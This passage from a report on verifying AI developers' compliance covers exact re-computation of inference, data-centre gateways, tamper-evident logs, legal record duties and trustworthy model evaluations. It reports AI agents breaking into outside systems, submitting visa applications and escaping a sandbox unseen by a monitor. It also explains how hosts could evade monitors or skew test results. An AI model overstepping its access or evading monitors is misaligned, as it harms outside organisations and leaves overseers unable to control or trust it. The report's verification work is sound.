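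Those bounds assume a trustworthy checking server, a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and a random selection that the attacker can't predict. A company worried about intruders can arrange all three itself, but if the company is the suspect, someone else has to arrange them. The gateway and the secure room would help them do so.

### Recording enough to match exactly

The other response is to remove the differences. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs on Nvidia chips gave identical results, down to the last bit, if the conditions were the same. To repeat a calculation exactly, a monitor needs to know five things:

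- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format the host used
- how the host divided the model among its chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step.

Of the settings, only the batch size changes while the system is running, and recording it takes one whole number per step. A host under inspection would have to avoid certain routines for compressed weights, because the chip adds up their partial results in whatever order they finish, and no record of the settings can reproduce that order.

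Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors. In one test, on part of a small Qwen model, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from the real chip. A monitor could therefore repeat the host's work without trusting or even owning an Nvidia chip. This takes modest computing power because the sample is small. Checking 3,200 exchanges a day, each of 6,000 tokens, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three large server processors running at 60 per cent of their top speed. Cankaya expects the real number to be at least ten times higher, because imitating another chip's rounding is slow.

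The program has imitated only a small model, of a simpler type than most leading models, although Cankaya found no new kinds of arithmetic in the more complex type. Nvidia's closed mathematical library was also an obstacle because the order in which it adds numbers is not public. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) has since reported software that matches the library's matrix multiplications bit for bit on three types of Nvidia chip, including the GB300.

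Developers can also write software whose results do not depend on the batch. According to Cankaya, Thinking Machines Lab did this in 2025, losing about 20 per cent in speed, and DeepSeek has reported minimal overhead for its V4 models. Such software makes checking simpler but removes some evidence of undeclared requests. When rounding depends on the batch size, a host that adds undeclared requests to a batch will usually change the results of the declared ones, and an exact check can reveal this. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could require the host to use software whose results do depend on the batch.

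Zero-knowledge proofs, which let the host show that a stated calculation gives a stated result without revealing the secret inputs, might eventually replace the secure room. Researchers disagree about how far off this is. One system, zkLLM, takes 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model. Karvonen and colleagues count one pass per token, so that a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, and they call the method impractical. Cankaya points out that the measured pass covered 2,048 tokens. A monitor checking a recorded answer needs only one pass, so about 30 chips could prove 3,200 answers a day. For spot checks, Cankaya's count seems right. However, leading models are much larger, and the proofs use whole-number arithmetic, which does not reproduce a chip's rounding exactly.

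### Training runs

All of these results concern inference. The idea of checking training by repeating parts of it is older. In Shavit's 2023 scheme, the chips would hash snapshots of the weights, and a monitor could later repeat the training between two snapshots. Cankaya's secure room could also repeat training steps, but the evidence would come from network links instead of the chips.

Checking a segment of a training run takes far more computation than checking an inference exchange. A declared run of 3 × 10^25 operations might have snapshots that divide it into 10,000 equal segments. If 1 per cent of the segments are false, the monitor must repeat about 300 segments, or 3 per cent of the run, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. Each segment takes 3 × 10^21 operations, about 2.5 million times as many as one of the 6,000-token exchanges above. Repeating one segment on one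 of Cankaya's server processors would take about six years, not counting the extra computation needed to imitate another chip. The monitor would need either fast AI chips in the room or much shorter segments and many more snapshots.

Exact matching is also harder for training, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a rounding difference carries forward. The calculations that correct the weights are also more likely to use routines that add results in whatever order they finish. Routines with a fixed order exist. Cankaya did not test training, but cites DeepSeek's report as evidence that developers of leading models already prefer fixed-order routines because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce.

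A training run can go on for weeks inside the data centre and send very little outside, so recording at the gateway would capture little of it. Cankaya therefore says that the monitored perimeter might have to enclose the entire cluster, or that the parties would have to tap the links between the chips, which carry far more data than the links to the outside. They would probably record only random samples of that traffic. Cankaya's separate research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists as unresolved whether a split signal on these internal links would need amplifying before it reached the receiver.

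Even a perfect match would show only that the declared run produced the declared model. To rule out a second run on the same chips, the monitor also has to account for what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

### What could still leave the building

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much information a dishonest host could still get past the gateway. By far the largest part comes from the small variations in AI outputs that a checker has to tolerate. They take the figure of 0.5 per cent from Rinberg and colleagues, which works out at about 0.1 bit per token. For a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the total is

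200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At 40 Mbit/s, a one-terabyte model could leave the data centre in under three days. Rinberg and colleagues calculated 200 days using the same leak per token, but for less traffic than a very large cluster sends out. The 40 Mbit/s rate is also a worst case, in which every chip runs at full capacity and the host controls every answer.

The main remedy is exact re-computation. If the host must record the five facts above and every sampled answer must match exactly, the host has no tolerated variation to exploit. Alternatively, the gateway could add a little noise before each token is finally chosen, enough to mask the rounding but not enough to spoil the answer. Cankaya and colleagues expect the extra delay to be negligible. For the smaller channels, they propose fixing the number and order of packets on each connection and searching the records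 for suspicious failure rates. Failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day, nearly three billion times less than the outputs.

The design does not try to stop every leaked bit, which its designers consider futile. A leak of 1,000 bits a day is useless to a host that wants to steal or share a whole model, but it is enough for a short message, so a long hidden computation with a very short answer could still be worthwhile. The design also puts no limit on secret messages going in, because users' requests can contain anything.

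### The assumption that there is no other link

The gateway can't do its job if the host can send data through a second cable. Cankaya and colleagues' central assumption is that no such hidden link exists. They leave this to physical security, which has to cover radio, power lines and heat as well as cables. Cankaya suggests guards or cameras, sensors that report nothing except an alarm, and filters on the power supply. The aim would be to hold any hidden link below about a thousand bits a second, since eliminating it is much harder. Even this limit would be hard for a monitor's sensors to enforce, because the host owns the building and may have built it with a hidden link in mind.

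A host could also run a forbidden computation and keep the results inside the data centre, perhaps to help with its next research project. The gateway's records would not show this until something left. A monitor can partly address this by comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done in the time, as in compute accounting.

Another method is memory wiping, in which the monitor fills all of a machine's memory with random data and then requests pieces of it from unpredictable places. A machine that still held a secret model would not have room for all the data, so it would fail unless it could fetch the missing pieces from somewhere else in time. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* uses experiments with Nvidia's H200 chips to estimate that a full wipe would take about 24 hours on the newer GB200, mostly because disks are slow to write. Leaving out the disks would cut this to 43 minutes,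 but a model could still be hidden on them. Done once a month, the full wipe would take up about 3 per cent of a data centre's working time and the short one about 0.1 per cent.

None of this applies to a data centre that the host never declared, a problem for a later section.

### Telling cheating from a fault

Cankaya distinguishes three ways a check in the secure room can go wrong. If the host can't produce the original, or the original doesn't match its hash, the host has failed the challenge outright. Even a broken disk would count as a failure, but the host can guard against that cheaply by keeping a second copy. If the original is genuine but the repeated calculation gives a different answer, the host may have lied about the work or the settings, or something may have malfunctioned. If the computers in the room disagree with one another, nothing leaves the room. The last two cases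 both call for an investigation.

If one honest record in 10,000 fails to match, an audit of 3,200 records has about a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one mismatch even when the host is entirely honest. If the parties treated every mismatch as a violation, they would falsely accuse an honest host at that same rate. Acting only on three or more mismatches would reduce false accusations to about one in 230 audits of honest hosts. However, it would also reduce the chance of catching a host that falsifies 0.1 per cent of its records from 96 per cent to about 68 per cent.

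Checking more records solves most of this problem. If a monitor checks 10,000 records and raises an alarm at five mismatches, the false-alarm rate is again about 0.4 per cent, and the chance of detection is over 98 per cent. But a monitor that audited every day would still raise a false alarm once or twice a year. "Anytime-valid" statistical tests keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often someone looks at the results. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) uses this approach to detect the theft of model weights.

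Statistics can show that there are too many mismatches but not who caused them. Cankaya leaves the procedure for investigating them to others. It should disclose more at each step and always end in a finding of either error or malice. It might begin by repeating the calculation on different equipment, which would expose a fault in the room. The parties could then open other records from the same server and hour. A stray error in one chip should affect a single record or recur in other records from that chip, while false settings would probably affect every record that shared them. The last step, which the host would like least, would be to examine the server itself.

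The monitor's system could also harm the host by reporting a false disagreement, either to discredit the host or to force it to disclose more. A third party's system helps because a two-to-one split suggests which system to check first. The split is not conclusive, since the third party may favour one side or its system may share a software bug with one of the others.

### What engineers have built so far

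The gateway was still a design when Cankaya and colleagues published it in 2026, and they wrote that it needed testing. Their software simulation of the header scrubbing ran at about 39 Mbit/s. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100,000 Mbit/s, about 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration with one AI server, one gateway and one checking server to take a small team a few months.

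Most of the parts have been in use elsewhere for years. The German stock exchange taps and timestamps its traffic with dozens of devices built around reconfigurable chips, and university researchers have built an active warden that handles 100 Gbit/s by reprogramming a commercial network switch. But Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a simpler device with its logic fixed in hardware, which nobody had made when Cankaya wrote. Cankaya also says engineers still have to validate and attack the cross-checks between the two sides' devices, which are central to the design.

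That attack matters more than a demonstration that the parts work together, because the Euratom trial at Springfields showed that a trouble-free run reveals little about cheating. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one team builds monitoring equipment and another tries to defeat it. The project aims to detect, among other things, relocated chips and network traffic above an approved level. Its first configuration uses a security module inside the server rather than Cankaya's gateway, so the results will apply to the gateway only indirectly.

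## Logs kept by the developer

An auditor who wants to know what happened inside the company will probably start with the developer's own logs, which are easier to read than all the raw traffic that a gateway at the edge of a data centre would record. Many of these logs now concern agents, AI models that carry out tasks by running programs, editing files and using websites.

| Record | What an entry would show | Who else may hold a matching record |
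|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Which employee or program used which model, and when | Usually nobody |
| Agents' actions | Each command, file and website the agent used | The owner of the website |
| Safeguards | Which filters and monitors were on | Users whose requests a filter blocked |
| Incidents | What went wrong, and when staff discovered it | Anyone the incident harmed |

Suppose a team switches off a monitor on Friday evening to speed up an experiment, and on Saturday an AI agent breaks into another company's server. On Monday, someone with administrator rights could edit the logs so the monitor appears to have been on all weekend. They could also change the recorded date of the break-in's discovery from Saturday to Monday, which would give the company two extra days to report it if the deadline runs from discovery.

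### A log that reveals rewriting

Engineers who protect websites have already built logs that reveal this kind of editing. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a "certificate authority" vouches that the site's public key belongs to the bank. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can vouch for an impostor. In 2011, hackers who had broken into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued a false certificate for Google. Certificate Transparency is a set of public certificate logs, which a bank can search for certificates issued in its name that it never requested. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe a system in which anyone can audit both the authorities and the logs.

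Each log is a hash tree. If a log holds eight certificates, the operator hashes each one to get h1 to h8, then hashes neighbouring pairs to get h12, h34, h56 and h78. Hashing those in pairs gives h1234 and h5678, and hashing these two together gives the top hash, which commits the operator to all eight certificates and their order.

To prove that the log includes certificate 3, the operator supplies three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then does the following:

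1. Hash certificate 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the top hash.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries contains about 20 hashes (2^20 is 1,048,576). *Right to History* (2026), which applies such logs to AI agents, cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which the proof for a log of 80 million events was 3 kilobytes.

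The auditor also needs to check that entries have only been added to the log since the last visit. Suppose the log had six entries on Monday and has eight on Tuesday. Monday's top hash was H(h1234, h56), where H is the hash function, and Tuesday's is H(h1234, H(h56, h78)). If the operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78, which together form a consistency proof, the auditor can rebuild both top hashes and see that Tuesday's log contains all of Monday's entries. If the operator had changed entry 2 overnight, h1234 would be different, and no one could feasibly find hashes that reproduce both top hashes.

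The proof works only if someone other than the operator has kept Monday's top hash. Otherwise the operator can edit entry 2, rebuild the whole tree and present it as the original. An operator could also keep two trees, one for the regulator and one for the auditor, each consistent with its own earlier versions. To prevent this, outside witnesses keep copies of the top hash and compare them. A witness needs only a few dozen bytes a day and learns nothing about the entries, so an insurer, a university and a foreign regulator could all serve as witnesses. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain, a public ledger copied on many computers, for the same purpose. *NovaFabric* (2026) adds a signed timestamp to the record of each agent session.

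The developer can still edit any log entry it made after the witnesses last received a top hash. If they receive one every Monday morning, the team in the example has the whole weekend to change its logs, but if they receive one every hour, it has at most an hour.

### Why browsers have it easier

Like any commitment, a hash tree preserves whatever the developer enters, even a false entry such as "monitor on" when the monitor was off. It also does not show that the developer entered every event.

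Certificate Transparency partly addresses missing entries, because browsers can reject certificates that are not in a log. Laurie and colleagues intend this to force authorities to log every certificate. Logs also issue signed timestamps as receipts. According to a draft of the standard, IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a log has operated incorrectly if it issues a timestamp for a certificate but cannot later prove that it includes that certificate.

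Browsers can reject unlogged certificates, which makes those certificates of little use to an impostor, but no comparable check stops an AI model from answering an unlogged request. The developer could program its servers to refuse any request without a receipt from the log, but because it controls the servers, it could also remove that check. Outside websites could require receipts from AI agents, though this would cover only what the agents do outside the company.

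Older methods of protecting logs have a similar limit. *NovaFabric* credits Schneier and Kelsey with a scheme that protects entries made before an intruder takes over the machine. The machine replaces its secret key after each entry and destroys the old one, so the intruder cannot forge earlier entries. If the suspect is the machine's owner, however, the log may have been untrustworthy from the start, leaving no honest entries to protect. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which tests whether a server can recover AI policy decisions it has acknowledged, makes a similarly limited claim. It describes its receipts as a local evidence mechanism, not a transparency system that outsiders can monitor.

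### Making gaps visible

One remedy is for the program that carries out an agent's commands to sign each log entry immediately, before it reaches a database that staff can edit. The branching boxes at Springfields similarly signed readings near the scale. *Right to History* proposes recording agents' actions at the operating-system level, where it should be harder for an agent to skip an entry. The developer also controls the operating system, so a monitor would still need equipment authentication or a separate recorder.

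Sequence numbers help reveal deleted entries. If a recorder numbers its entries from 1 to 5,000, deleting number 4,817 leaves an obvious gap, but deleting the last ten leaves a log that ends at 4,990 with no gap. Signed heartbeats solve this problem. Every minute, the recorder sends the witnesses a signed message containing its latest number. If one of these messages contains the number 5,000, the developer must later be able to produce 5,000 entries.

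When the heartbeats stop, the monitor knows something has happened but not whether it was a fault, as with the Russian stations in 2019. The developer could also restart a recorder with a new key and begin numbering again at 1, so the monitor needs a register of recorders and a rule that the developer must explain every restart. Special hardware can make restarts harder to hide. *Right to History* describes Attested Append-Only Memory, a design by Chun and colleagues that puts a small append-only record in the trusted part of a computer. It slowed the system they tested by only about 4 per cent.

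None of these methods reveals an event that never reached a recorder, because the event never received a number. If the team in the example had run its agent on a server with no recorder, the official log would have no missing numbers.

### Comparing the log with other people's records

A monitor can check the developer's logs for missing events by comparing them with records the developer doesn't control. If the developer rents its chips, for example, the cloud company's bill gives an independent total of chip-hours. Some of the chip-hours missing from the logs will belong to idle or broken chips, and the developer should be able to show which.

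A developer that owns its data centre has no such bill, but it usually has an electricity supplier. Suppose 10,000 chips each draw 1.5 kilowatts when working and 0.5 when idle, including their share of the cooling. According to the logs, half of them were idle for an eight-hour night. The expected consumption is

(5,000 × 1.5 + 5,000 × 0.5) × 8 = 80,000 kilowatt-hours.

If the supplier's meter shows 110,000, about 3,750 of the supposedly idle chips were working. A 2 per cent error in the comparison could hide 200 chips, and an on-site generator could hide many more. The meter also doesn't measure what the chips were doing. If an agent broke into a server during an approved experiment, the reading would hardly change.

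Customers have copies of their own requests and answers, and can ask for proof that the log includes them. If 1% of customer entries are missing, a few hundred random checks will probably find at least one missing entry. These checks don't cover the developer's internal use of its models, because customers have no copies of those requests and answers.

Outsiders are best placed to notice what agents do to them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests. The owners of those systems may have their own access logs. In another case, a State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The department that received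 the applications could compare them with Anthropic's account. A victim that never notices an intrusion can't provide such a check, and a skilled intruder may also alter the victim's logs.

### What the law required by December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the most extensive rules on keeping and showing records. Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice, and CSET explains that regulators will then presume they comply with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years and incident reports for at least five. They must report some incidents, such as those affecting critical infrastructure, within two days. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, they must also keep their model documentation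 up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models. It also wants developers to record relevant information continuously, because traces of what led to an incident are easily overwritten before anyone knows they matter, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. But these duties do not require an outsider to authenticate the logs. The Commission could use its access to a model to check some claims about what the model can do, but not to find out who has used it.

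*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

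Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception of the developer counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The weekend break-in described above would probably not qualify if nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer.

SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but doesn't require an outsider to authenticate the records behind them. A large developer must say how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, and it could truthfully answer that none did. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. Members of the public can also report incidents, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, but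 the state's Office of Emergency Services is required to review only developers' reports.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Like SB 53, it leaves the underlying records with the developer and does not require an outsider to authenticate them.

### The auditors in the White House accord

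On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Mascellino lists four steps: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee all of this. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies already did some of these things or had promised to.

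The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, so an auditor could start a month before there is a standard to audit against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

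It is also unclear how much the auditors will examine records. An auditor who checks whether a monitor was on throughout a test needs the logs from that test. But The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the auditors' task as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which an auditor might do mostly by testing models. None of the four steps requires the auditor to authenticate the developer's logs, although a good auditor might insist on it.

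Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. An auditor who finds a gap in the logs can report it to the board, and could presumably resign if the board ignored it. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will become law. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, already included audits by independent verification organisations, but Congress has not passed it.

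*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the White House's AI task force, which oversees the accord, also told developers to report incidents. That instruction followed the visa applications and gives the government more declarations, but testing them would still require records from another source.

### Employees who know what the log omits

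An employee may know that a colleague switched off a recorder, or that a team moved its experiment to a server without one, which a monitor can't learn from hashes or sequence numbers. Employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge, so a monitor should treat their statements as claims to test. A tip that includes the date and the server makes testing much easier, because the monitor can ask for the right record immediately, while random checks would almost certainly miss a single false record among a million. If witnesses hold the top hash from that day, the developer can't correct the record undetected before handing it over.

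California bars developers from punishing such employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

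However, these protections apply only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who maintains the logging servers might not qualify, despite being the person most likely to notice missing entries. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees. The special protections also do not cover disclosures to journalists or to private auditors like those in the White House accord. Duball cites a New York Times report, based partly on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models. This was months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The special protections would not cover an employee who gave a newspaper such emails.

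Employees who disclose a problem are also easier to identify when few people know about it. If five employees opened a file in the week before a disclosure, the company can find all five in its access log. A better log makes it easier for the employer to work out who talked. Auditors could guard against this by collecting many unrelated records along with the one they want.

### Logs full of secrets

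Developers can reasonably object that their logs would reveal far too much to an auditor. The logs can contain users' medical questions and unpublished source code. Employees' requests may reveal what the company plans to build next, and an agent's log could show an outsider how to get into the company's systems. SB 53 partly addresses this objection by allowing developers to redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify what they remove as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

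A hash tree lets the developer disclose less, by giving witnesses only the top hash and later revealing only the few entries that an auditor selects. The proof for each entry includes hashes of other entries, but these reveal nothing useful if the developer added a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Heartbeats still reveal how busy a system is, but the developer can disguise this by adding dummy entries.

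Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, goes further and proposes that no auditor read any entries. Both sides would inspect a program, run it on the private log in a protected computer and release only the result. The program might count the hours an agent ran with its monitor off. Harack argues that code has an advantage over human inspectors because they can remember whatever they see. He thinks existing confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but warns against relying on it for state secrets. The result will also be wrong if the log is wrong, so he would combine such programs with commitments that the hardware generates when the original computation runs.

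A user may have a legal right to have a conversation erased, but removing an entry from an append-only hash tree looks like tampering. The usual solution is to put only a hash of the conversation in the tree and store the text separately, so that the developer can erase the text and leave the tree intact. But a developer could then destroy an incriminating record and claim that a user had asked it to. The auditor would need to see the user's request, dated before the audit began, and preferably confirm it with the user.

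## Test results produced on the developer's machines

An evaluation result can mislead in at least five ways even if none of its numbers are forged. For example, a developer's log may correctly show that a new model completed only 2 of 20 practice cyberattacks, but an auditor could still be wrong to conclude that the model is a poor hacker.

| Problem | How a true score misleads |
|---|---|
| Another version | The developer improved the model after the test |
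| Different settings | Users will give the model more time or better tools than the testers did |
| Selected runs | The developer repeated the test and reported the result it preferred |
| Known questions | The developer trained the model on the questions |
| Too little effort | The testers never found the instructions that bring out the model's full ability |

All of these can happen by accident. Even a model's prior exposure to the test questions can be accidental, since training data often include copies of published tests. A developer with something to hide can also arrange them deliberately, and the report would look the same either way.

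### A stronger version after the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading AI systems before and after release, according to the British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* says the attack would take human experts about 20 hours. The first version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that AISI received took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, The Decoder reported. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model, which succeeded in 6 of 10.

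Ten attempts are too few to prove much. If the two versions had been equally good, the newer one would still have had at least this large a share of the nine successes about 18 per cent of the time. But UK AISI also reported that the newer version was the first model to complete both of its simulated networks, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes it as much stronger than the early one. Some of the published test results came from the early version, which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, so some people argued that Mythos Preview was not notably better than GPT-5.5. That was true of the early version, but Anthropic's partner organisations had received the stronger one.

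The same gap can arise whenever outsiders test a model before its release. METR's (2026) observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 23 September, were based on an early snapshot. Anthropic released the model nearly seven weeks later, on 9 November.

### Settings and selected runs

Test settings can affect a score even when the model stays the same. UK AISI found that models kept getting further through the 32-step attack as it raised their token budgets, up to 100 million per attempt. An evaluator that stopped at 10 million would have honestly reported a lower score.

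A success rate also depends on which runs the evaluator counts, so a developer could quote whichever accurate figure suited it. In another AISI test, models tried to get out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45 per cent of its attempts, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 succeeded in about 16 per cent of all runs.

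Choosing which runs to report is even easier. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts at some attack. It has a 15 per cent chance of succeeding at most once in a batch of ten attempts. A developer that runs ten batches has an 80 per cent chance of getting at least one such result, and could make the model look safer by publishing only that batch. An auditor can guard against this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and asking for a signed, numbered record of every run.

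### From the weights to the score

Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for an evaluation that rival states could accept. The evaluator must have tested the right model, both sides' secrets must stay safe, and the test must measure what it is supposed to measure. Cryptography can help with the first two. A chain of evidence built on their proposals would run from the training of the model to its use by customers:

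1. The developer hashes the finished weights and gives the evaluator the hash before the test.
2. The monitor repeats part of the declared training run and checks that the run ends in weights with the same hash.
3. The evaluator writes the questions and keeps them secret. It gives the developer a hash of them, so that it can't replace a question after seeing the answers.
4. Both sides approve the program that will run the test. A protected computer loads the weights, checks their hash, runs the test and signs a record that ties the score to the weights, the questions and the program.
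5. The computers that later serve the model to customers sign the hash of the weights they have loaded, and the monitor compares it with the hash from the test.

If a developer commits to its weights before the evaluator reveals the test questions, it can't train those weights on the questions. An evaluator that sends questions to a model on the developer's servers also gives the developer those questions, and should probably not reuse them to test a later model.

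A hash of the weights alone does not identify what customers get. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and gives approved organisations access to Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A developer could remove a safeguard without changing the hash of the weights, so its commitment has to cover the safeguards, the software and the model's standing instructions as well.

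Any change to a model's weights also alters the hash, and Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between the outside tests and the release. They suggest an audit trail, a protected record of every change, which could show that the released version comes from the tested one with only a few alterations. It is hard to say how few alterations would be acceptable, because a short round of extra training might change the weights very little and still teach the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

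In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers had mostly solved how to match models in principle but would need one to four years to make it work in practice. They were unsure whether existing chips could withstand a determined state. They wrote that, in the meantime, outside evaluations relied almost entirely on trusting developers not to act as adversaries.

### A test inside a protected computer

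In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of the test run and of the later check on the served model. They used a trusted execution environment, a shielded part of a processor, on machines rented from Amazon.

The environment first proves to both sides what software it is running. The developer then sends its weights and the evaluator sends its questions and test program, all encrypted so that only the environment can read them. The environment runs the test in a sandbox, in case either side has sent malicious code. It releases only one overall score, in a signed record that is added to a public log. When the developer later puts the model into service, a second environment will not start unless the weights match the ones in the log. The customer gets a signed record with each answer, which links the question and the answer to the model and its score.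 A customer who receives a dangerous answer could show this record to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

The team tried this with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that has 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each to fit into the environment. They put 500 prompts from each of three standard tests to it and compared the results with those of unprotected machines:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct answers on an exam-style test |
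|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, protected | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, unprotected | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| AI chip, unprotected, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Protecting the test multiplied its cost by 2.2, and using an ordinary processor instead of an AI chip multiplied it by another 21.7. The protected test was therefore about 48 times as expensive as a normal one, and it was more than 100 times slower. Speed is a greater obstacle than cost. At the measured rate, a 100-million-token attempt at AISI's simulated network would cost only $5,800 but take nearly 21 months. Extra machines would not help much because each step of an attack depends on the one before.

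Schnabl and colleagues expect that AI chips with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. In 2025, however, that protection did not extend across multiple chips, and leading models need many.

With compression, the model tested is again not the one on sale. The prototype can sign a record that the compressed model came from the large one, so that its score can be used in place of the large model's. But the compressed model gave fewer correct answers, partly because it also worked with a shorter context. In a test of dangerous skills, the certified score would therefore understate the ability of the model on sale and make it look safer than it is.

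Everyone involved must also trust the maker of the protected hardware. Running the test on several makers' products would let each party rely on the result from the maker it preferred, but a flaw in any of the products would expose the weights and the questions. In the prototype, a cloud company owned the machines. If the developer had owned them, it could have tried to extract their keys.

### Proving a score without a trusted chip

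A zero-knowledge proof does not require that trust because anyone can check the mathematics. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes how a developer could publish a score with a proof that it came from a model whose weights have a particular hash. To show that a customer is using the same model, the developer would send the model's answer with a proof containing the same hash.

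*zkLLMPoT* (2026) sets out a similar proof for language models. The auditor knows the model's structure, the test text, the commitment to the weights and the claimed result, and learns only that the hidden weights are consistent with all of these. Because the test text is public, the developer has to commit to its weights before seeing the text, and the evaluator needs new text for each model.

The proofs are slow to produce. zkLLM needs 803 seconds to prove each 2,048-token pass through a 13-billion-weight model. At one pass per question, a test of 500 multiple-choice questions would take one chip between four and five days. The 100-million-token attack would take one chip about 15 months, although many chips could share this work because the text already exists. For a model with a trillion weights, the proofs would take about 77 times as long if proving time grew in proportion to model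 size.

A proof of this kind also covers only the model's own arithmetic. In a hacking test, the score depends just as much on the simulated network, and whoever set up that network could have left it too easy or too hard to attack. A misconfigured test can also have worse results than a wrong score. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, before the four intrusions by Claude that the company disclosed, the model had been told in an evaluation partner's set-up that it was in a simulation without internet access, when it was actually connected. Even a perfect proof of Claude's calculations would not have revealed that connection.

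### Asking the same questions again

A much cheaper check, which Scher and Thiergart also suggest, is to repeat the test on the model that customers use. Suppose the tested model answered 60 per cent of 500 questions correctly and the served model answers 50 per cent. If the models were the same, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 700 tries, so the evaluator would have good reason to suspect that they differ. A gap of two percentage points would be little evidence of a change, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

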